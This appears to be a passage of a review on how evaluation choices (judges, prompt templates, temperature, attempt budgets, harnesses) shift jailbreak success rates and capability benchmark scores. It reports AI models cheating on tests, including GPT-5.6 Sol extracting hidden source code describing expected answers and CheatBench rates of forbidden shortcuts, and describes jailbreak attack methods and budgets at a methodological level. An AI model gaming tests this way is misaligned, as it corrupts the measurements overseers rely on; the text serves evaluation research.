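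Wang and colleagues compared Crescendo with PAIR and with Violent Durian, an attack that applies rhetorical pressure from the first turn. On each of the six models, the three attacks rank in the same order under both rules, but the gaps between them can change a great deal. On GPT-4o, Crescendo leads Violent Durian by 1 point under the strict rule and by 31 points under the lenient one, because Crescendo often obtains partial answers.

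The two rules define success differently, so the rankings may both be correct. An operator worried about any leak of dangerous detail has reason to prefer the lenient rule. However, the judge evaluated only the current response, so it could not detect harmful content that a user might assemble from several turns.

Moving a numerical threshold is a milder change and, unlike the changes that caused the reversals above, can leave a ranking unchanged. In an April 2026 evaluation of strategic reasoning, the ranking of 11 models stayed stable at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. This result concerns only the threshold, and a different judge or prompt could still change the order.

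### Checking judges against people

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is wrong. That takes human labels, and a few studies have them.

Guan and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests, but the gap shrank when people judged the responses. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that o1 resisted 274 requests and Claude 247 under the automated judge. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap of 8.6 percentage points (p ≈ 0.004). In the human review reported in the original paper's appendix, o1 resisted 92% of requests and Claude 90%, a gap well within sampling error (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had understated Claude's resistance by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues don't dispute the original paper's overall conclusion, which also rests on larger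 internal data sets.

A judge's errors can differ between systems because the systems write differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this with 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of which a majority of three annotators had labelled harmful. A language model rewrote each response as bullet points, as news and as a story. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels gave the new versions the same labels in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the responses were.

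The table shows the false negative rate, the share of harmful responses that a judge passed as safe.

| Judge | Original responses | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest rise, 24 points, means the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses. This is the worst result among 12 combinations of judge and style, so it is weak evidence of how a typical judge performs. Llama Guard missed no more harmful responses in story form than in their original form, although it wrongly flagged three more safe ones.

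Errors of this size could create a gap between two equally successful attacks. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed half the time, one producing plain answers and the other stories. With the HarmBench classifier's measured error rates, the judge-error formula from the second section gives expected ASRs of 55% for the plain answers and 39% for the stories. Similar errors might partly explain why the classifier used by Nguyen and colleagues counted no successes for DeepInception, which asks for fiction, but that was a different classifier, which nobody has tested on restyled text.

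The largest set of human labels comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. (The introduction gives 6,442, but the researchers labelled 2,370 and hired annotators labelled 4,272, which adds up to 6,642.) They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was in the fifties, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the area under the ROC curve on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where guessing gives 0.5.

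Two of these judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, also appear in *Know Thy Judge*, where they were 83% and 92% accurate on the original responses. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. The mix of labels doesn't explain it, because both samples were half harmful and half harmless.

To save money, Schwinn and colleagues sent human annotators only the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, since most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal. This filter removed nearly all the easy harmless cases. The harmless responses that remained had already been mislabeled by one judge, and similar judges are likely to mislabel them too. Suppose a test produces 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that a judge always labels correctly and 1,000 are like those in this sample. A judge that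 labels 55% of the difficult ones correctly would be 95.5% accurate overall. The "coin flip" result therefore applies to responses that another judge has already flagged, not to all the responses in a red-team test.

That narrower finding is still serious, because an ASR counts flagged responses. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or about 22%. Their standard for harm wasn't especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. The share doesn't represent red-team tests in general, because it depends on which attacks, models and flagged responses were sampled. For example, the Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response.

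Schwinn and colleagues correct each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which they estimate from the human labels. In one comparison, this moves Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged response. It lowers the ASR too much when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, a request with ten would have a 92% chance of at least one harmful response. Errors on the same request tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that confidence grows with the number of flagged responses.

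The correction also leaves out the successes that the judge missed. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT's judge passed as safe, so the study can't estimate that judge's true or false positive rate. An attack that tends to produce harmful stories might have many missed successes, and multiplying its ASR by precision would lower its score further. To compare attacks fairly, researchers would need to label at least a random sample of the unflagged responses from each attack.

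Using several judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. On some requests in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. A rule like the one in *MT-JailBench* filters out false successes that only some judges accept, but keeps those that all three accept.

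## Re-running attacks with different budgets and model settings

Testers have to re-run an attack to see what a model would have written with another system prompt, at another temperature or on a tenth attempt, because re-scoring saved responses can't show this. Re-running takes far more resources than re-scoring, so most of the experiments below cover only a few models and 50 or 100 requests.

### Chat template, system prompt and precision

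Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the automated suffix search, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench requests. They counted a request as broken if any prompt tried during the search succeeded.

| Chat template | Filter on the attack's tokens | Number format | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | Standard GCG code | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
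| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A careful researcher might have chosen any of the first five set-ups. Of these, the two with the highest and lowest ASRs differ in both template and number format. Compared with the third row, changing only the template raises the ASR by 8 points, changing only the number format lowers it by 6, and the two other filters change it by 1 and 4.

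With 100 requests, these single changes could be due to chance. If the results came from separate samples, two ASRs near 80% would have to differ by about 11 points for the 95% confidence interval of the difference to exclude zero. A paired analysis might detect smaller effects, but it would need the results for each request.

The 30-point drop without a system prompt is much too large to be sampling error. Beyer and colleagues include that row to warn against ignoring the developer's instructions. Those instructions differ between models, though. The same researchers left out the system prompt when they attacked Llama 2, because that is the recommended practice for that model. A tester who wants identical conditions for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 therefore has to depart from the recommendation for one of them.

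The experiment tests only Llama 3.1, so it doesn't show whether other models' ASR would change by the same amount. If another model had an ASR of 60% in every set-up, Llama 3.1 would look less safe than that model in the first five rows and safer in the last.

### Mistakes and assumptions in the attack code

Some differences come from errors and shouldn't be counted as effects of reasonable configuration choices. GCG steers a model towards a chosen opening for its response. Llama 2 puts an invisible space token before every response, and attack code that omits this token targets an opening the model would almost never produce. Beyer and colleagues tested both versions of the code on 100 requests. After 250 steps, the correct code reached an ASR of 91% and the faulty code reached 63%. The faulty code would make Llama 2 look 28 percentage points safer, and a tester couldn't detect the error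 from the model's visible text.

The token filter in the standard GCG code is supposed to exclude attack prompts that no user could type, but it lets some through. Correcting this lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 by only 1 point.

The chosen opening can also favour some models over others. HarmBench uses the same style of cheerful, compliant opening for all of them. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely several models were to begin that way when answering harmless requests, and the results varied widely. The opening was especially unlikely for several models with extra safety training, so they may resist the attack partly because they wouldn't use that phrase anyway.

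R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, also holds up fairly well against other attacks that try to make the model start its response with the same openings. But it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed opening, so a ranking based only on GCG and similar attacks would overstate R2D2's safety.

### Temperature and random seed

Red-team studies usually set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most likely next token. Beyer and colleagues consider this unrealistic because chat products normally pick tokens with some randomness, so a model that refuses at temperature 0 may still sometimes give a harmful answer in ordinary use.

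*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect of randomness without any attack. Four models responded to 876 plain harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The middle columns show the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

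| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

On average, the share of requests that changed label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, between 18% and 28% of requests changed label, depending on the model. More seeds would raise these figures, because a request counts as changed if even one label differs. Copyright requests were the least stable category, and also the most sensitive to the judge's prompt in Zhang's experiment.

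For Llama 3.1, the verdict from a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

A model's overall refusal rate is more stable than the label on any one request, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose each of the 876 requests had an independent 10% chance of getting a label other than its usual one. The refusal rate would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point. That could easily reverse the order of Gemma and Llama, which are 0.8 points apart, but it would not erase Qwen 3's 11-point lead over the next model. With 100 requests, the standard deviation would be about 3 points.

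The changes at temperature 0 are surprising because the model should give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes them to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. Chouldechova and colleagues also got slightly different responses at a setting that should have produced only one, possibly because they had split the model across several graphics cards. They had already switched from one 16-bit number format to another because the first was unstable.

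### One response against 392

Temperature can have a much larger effect when testers count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works. This matters for the published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Huang and colleagues, who developed Generation Exploitation, sampled eight responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token, for a total of 392 responses per request. GCG had only one response per request, generated from the final prompt after 500 optimization steps.

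Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using prompts from its intermediate steps. They didn't run that test, so it's still unknown which attack is better at equal budgets. Instead, they checked whether the decoding settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They took 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting, then calculated both the one-attempt and the any-of-49 ASR.

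For the 13B model, the one-attempt attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 ASR rose as the settings became more random. Unlike the 13B model, the 7B model had a one-attempt ASR that increased with temperature.

The one-attempt and any-of-49 ASRs diverge because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, so both ASRs are 20%. At a high temperature, the first 20 succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 10% of the time. The one-attempt ASR is still 20%, but the any-of-49 ASR is over 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues' histograms show a similar pattern. As temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while others went from almost no chance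 of success to a small chance.

GCG's published figure of 0.31 is for one attempt, and it is higher than the roughly 0.2 measured for the decoding settings in the rerun. This suggests that Generation Exploitation led because of its extra responses. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't establish that GCG is the better attack.

### Repeating an unchanged request

If many attempts can raise an ASR this much, a fair baseline is to send the plain request as many times as the attack is tried. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, giving each attack about 50 tries per request but sending the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests had an ASR of 0.31 and the best attack had 0.88 ± 0.04. Most of the other attacks scored below 0.6.

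Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.83 when they counted a request as successful if any of its 50 attempts succeeded. This was higher than the published figures for most of the attacks.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier released with Generation Exploitation, which they were already using for their other experiments, instead of the judge Chu and colleagues used. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses but advise against comparing the figures directly.

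The result is good evidence that a one-try baseline was too weak, but it is not good evidence that the best attack is no better than asking 50 times. The same classifier counted many useless back-translations as successes in the judge comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, and here it had 50 chances per request to make a mistake. Many of the 160 requests are also ordinary questions that a safe model could answer.

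Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with more clearly harmful requests. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. In their main experiment, with one response per request, the ASR for these requests was 0% under all three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge.

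One of the researchers also read the responses informally, without written criteria, and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. This reading largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge.

A very small chance of success per response can produce such a result. If every request had the same 0.7% chance per response, the any-of-100 ASR would be 50%. A test with one response to each of the 50 requests would then find no successes about 70% of the time. Judging errors at a similar rate could produce the same ASR, so the manual reading is important evidence, even though it was informal.

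### Changing the budgets of two attacks

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of DeepInception and the rewriting attack on Vicuna by changing their budgets. The rewriting attack has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds. The Qwen3 judge scored both attacks.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
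| Revised budgets | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. With 50 requests, both gaps are larger than sampling error would normally produce. However, nobody repeated the full runs to see how much the results vary, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

The DeepInception result reflects only a change in the number of attempts, since the model answered the same prompt five times instead of once. In the rewriting attack, however, each round builds on the previous one, so cutting five searches to one removed four starting points as well as up to 20 responses. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

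The number of starting points could explain most of the drop. If each search were an independent attempt with a 16% chance of success, five searches would succeed about 58% of the time, not far from the 64% observed. Testing this would require running five short searches with the same total number of responses as one long search.

The revised budgets match the number of responses but not the amount of computation, because rewriting also uses the target model to rephrase requests and check for refusals. Attacks can rank differently depending on whether testers count computation or responses. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG with default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per request, plus 500 backward passes, which each take more computation, but only one full response from the target. PAIR needs about 60,000 forward passes but up to 60 responses. A tester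 would therefore have to run GCG for fewer steps to match the attacks on computation, or give PAIR fewer attempts to match them on responses.

It is reasonable to measure an attack's budget in either computing or queries. An attacker with a private copy of a model is mostly limited by computing, while one who uses a commercial service has to worry about the number of queries. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the attack success rate (ASR) before comparing attacks, and showing how ASR grows with the budget. GCG is considered inefficient partly because of its default number of steps, but it reached high ASRs with far fewer steps in their runs.

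### Response length

Testers also decide how long a response can be and how much of it the judge reads. HarmBench found that ASR falls as responses get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that this is a judging problem, because adding text to the end of a harmful response shouldn't make it harmless unless the model takes back what it said. With keyword matching, the likely cause is that a longer response has more chances to contain a phrase from the list of refusals.

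Part of the effect could still be real. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can start to comply, then change course and give a safe answer. If the tester cuts the response short, the judge gets only the opening and may count the attack as a success. A short limit would then make models that recover look worse than models that refuse immediately, even if neither gives any harmful detail. It could also make a long-winded model look safer than it is if its harmful content comes after the cut-off.

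Studies don't use a standard response length. Some limit how much the model writes, and others limit how much the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the whole response, since that is what a user would see. None of the experiments in this section tests several models at several lengths, so they don't show how much the limit changes the gap between models.

### Two summaries of many variants

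An attack with several adjustable settings has a different ASR for each combination, but papers often publish only the highest one or a small selection. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two figures to publish alongside it. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

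It is 0 if every variant does equally well and approaches 1 if nearly all the success comes from one variant out of many. The second is Union Coverage (UC), the share of requests that at least one variant breaks:

$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V}S(v)\right|}{|P|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of variants, $S(v)$ is the set of requests that variant $v$ breaks, and $P$ is the set of all requests tested.

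Maple and colleagues calculated both for two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. For PAIR, they combined three instruction templates with limits of one, two or three rounds of revision. For bijection learning, which sends requests in a code that it first teaches the model, they combined six levels of encoding with six numbers of teaching examples.

| Attack and target | Variants | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
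|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Union Coverage is 18 to 33 points above the best single variant in every row. The best attack success rate for bijection learning on Mistral is about five times the mean, and Maple and colleagues conclude that the best rate greatly overstates the attack's typical performance.

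However, what counts as typical depends on which variants the tester includes. The next table shows the figures for bijection learning on Mistral, recalculated from the published results for all 36 variants.

| Variants included | Number | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| One teaching example, any encoding | 6 | 81% | 31.3% | 0.61 | 96% |
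| Strongest encoding setting, any number of examples | 6 | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 | 95% |

The best variant is the same in all three rows, but the VSM ranges from 0.19 to 0.80. Adding settings that rarely work lowers the mean and so raises the VSM. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Leaving them out would lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 without changing Union Coverage.

The strongest encoding setting, as Maple and colleagues define it, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it doesn't encode the request at all. A tester could reasonably exclude it from the set as a different attack, which would lower the best ASR on Mistral from 81% to 28%. The paper doesn't report a result for the plain requests, so readers can't tell how much of the 81% comes from the attack.

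Union Coverage has a different weakness. It can only stay the same or rise as variants are added, because each one is another attempt. With three rounds of revision, the three PAIR templates had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral and together broke 88% of the requests. Maple and colleagues take this as evidence that the templates succeed on different requests. But PAIR involves randomness, so running the best template three times would probably also break more requests than running it once. If the runs were independent and every request had the same chance of being broken, three runs of the best template would break 97%. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others. Without that figure for comparison, it is unclear how much the variety of templates adds.

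### The best, average or combined result

An obvious reply to this proposal is that attackers don't choose settings at random, so the best ASR is the one that matters. Maple and colleagues agree that it is worth reporting, but argue that it misses requests that only other variants break. The three summaries answer different questions:

- The best ASR estimates what an attacker can achieve with the strongest setting tested. It is somewhat too high if the tester picked that setting on the same requests, for the same reason as a threshold tuned on the test set.
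- Union Coverage applies to an attacker who tries every variant and can recognise a success. Comparing two attacks this way is fair only if they have similar budgets.
- The mean ASR is what someone would expect after picking a variant at random from the set. It says little about a determined attacker, but a large gap between it and the best ASR warns researchers that they may need to tune the attack before using it as a baseline.

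Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1 ASR" for the success rate of the best single attack variant across all requests, while others use it for the share of requests that any variant breaks. For bijection learning on Mistral, the first figure is 81% and the second is 100%.

Attacks can rank differently by best ASR than by mean ASR. On Mistral, bijection learning has a higher best ASR than PAIR (81% vs. 69%) but a lower mean (15.9% vs. 39.7%). The ranking by mean also depends on which variants are included. With only the strongest encoding setting for bijection learning and only three rounds for PAIR, bijection learning has the higher mean (65.7% vs. 59.0%).

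The ranking of the two target models is more stable. PAIR's ASR on Mistral ranges from 17% to 69% across the nine variants, but its ASR on Qwen3-0.6B is higher in all nine, by 6 to 25 points. With bijection learning, the ASR is higher on Mistral in 21 of the 36 variants and zero on both models in the other 15. The ranking under each attack therefore never reverses, despite large swings in ASR, but the two attacks produce opposite rankings. The attacks test different threats, so neither ranking alone can support a general claim that one model is safer.

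## Sensitivity studies of capability and agent benchmarks

Configuration also affects results on capability benchmarks, which test tasks such as answering science questions, solving puzzles or writing software. Whether an answer is correct is usually easier to establish than whether a response is harmful, so these benchmarks make it easier to tell a change in a system's behaviour from a scoring error.

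### Prompt format and answer scoring

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing the format of prompts without changing their meaning could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so a tester who uses one format for every model may accidentally favour some of them. A large 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues found that rewording prompts also changed accuracy significantly and could change model rankings.

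Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Under conventional scoring, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

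The table shows how closely the models' rankings agreed from one template to another, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's tau, it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
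| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows compare the same four open-weight models under both methods. (For NarrativeQA under conventional scoring, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.)

The MATH result supports the argument because rankings were stable with the benchmark's conventional scoring program and no more stable with the judge. That program simplifies expressions and checks whether two are equivalent, so it can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

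The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because two things changed at once. Conventional scoring on those benchmarks compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, whereas the judge reads an answer that the model has written. Rankings may have become more stable because the models could write an answer, because the judge was better at recognising it, or both. Either way, the scoring method caused much of the instability, but rigid matching of written answers doesn't fully explain it.

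Some sensitivity remains after the change of scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation averaged 0.50. With four models, a single swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.8, so the order often changed by more than that. Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the other 48%, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others, which no scoring method could fix. Twelve templates give each verdict many chances to change, and a small model probably guesses at many of these questions.

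On ARC-Challenge, the remaining instability in the rankings is mostly between Llama 3.1 and Ministral, which averaged 82.6% and 83.5% under the judge. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point across templates. If their scores vary independently, two randomly chosen templates will rank these two models in different orders about 40% of the time. If no other models changed places, the average correlation would be 0.92, which matches the reported value. The other gaps between adjacent models in this group of four are at least 2.4 points, so changing the template would rarely reverse them.

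Individual models' scores varied much less under the judge. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, but had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5, so the intended figure is probably 1.7.) Conventional scoring therefore distorted both the models' scores and their ranking. With the judge, the ranking was reliable on ARC-Challenge for all but the closest pair, but it was still unreliable on GPQA Diamond.

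### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers. Agent benchmark tasks take many steps, so the harness also controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out. Its score compares a system's performance with a human baseline. In September 2026 the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

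| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are each harness's best result and come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is 35.9 points. The table also shows that scores vary across effort settings by 45 points on the Standard harness but only about 3 on the Provider Adapter. A tester who varied one setting at a time would miss this interaction.

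The harnesses differ in how they handle memory. On the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

OpenAI had tested similar changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages after the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation fits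 ARC Prize's later results for Astra. Both of Sol's scores are below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

ARC Prize treats Astra's two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. A researcher comparing models needs the Standard result, but a customer who plans to use those features may care more about the Provider Adapter result. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of result with labels.

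Readers can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still leads, but by about 55 points instead of 92.

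ARC Prize's report gives results on both harnesses only for Astra, so it can't show whether the choice of harness would change the models' ranking. Strands Agents, a software vendor, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 on its own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's. If that result is right and comes from equally difficult games, two models about 33 points apart on the Standard harness both score almost 100% with harnesses that suit them, so the top of the ranking might become much closer. However, the vendor was testing its own product, and scores so close to the maximum would be weak evidence of which model is better.

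ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code. Astra built a small set of tools for each game, including maps, search programs and planners. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together and doesn't treat the test conditions as equivalent to those for humans.

### Cheating and the 50% time horizon

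METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

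To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an $h$ of 8 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 33% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. These rates are averages across tasks, and results on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

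In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate for Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

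| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rules for estimating what Sol can do without cheating make different assumptions about how it would have performed had it not cheated. The usual rule assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, which probably understates its ability. Counting those attempts as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the remaining attempts, but METR then had no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates both lie outside the interval for the usual rule.

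METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judges from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that its software and research abilities are not far beyond those of the best existing models.

It is unclear whether the lenient rule changes the order of the models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places Sol's 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The lenient rule's estimate of 270 hours would put Sol far above both, but the published estimates for the Claude models follow the usual rule. A fair comparison would apply the lenient rule to all three.

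The scoring rule probably doesn't affect every model equally. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, which measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. CheatBench uses different tasks from METR's, so its rates can't be used to correct METR's estimates, but they suggest that a lenient rule would help some models much more than others. METR also believes that the wording of the prompt and task can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change a model's horizon by giving a clearer instruction, even with the same scoring rule.

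### METR's modelling assumptions

In March, before the Sol evaluation, METR (2026) examined how its statistical choices affected its estimates. It had just fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The study focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes was the longest at the time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
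|---|---|
| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for other models |
| Cap human task times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in human task times | Perhaps 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6 with METR's usual curve |

The choice of curve matters because there are few very long tasks. An unexpected failure on a task that takes a person only minutes flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

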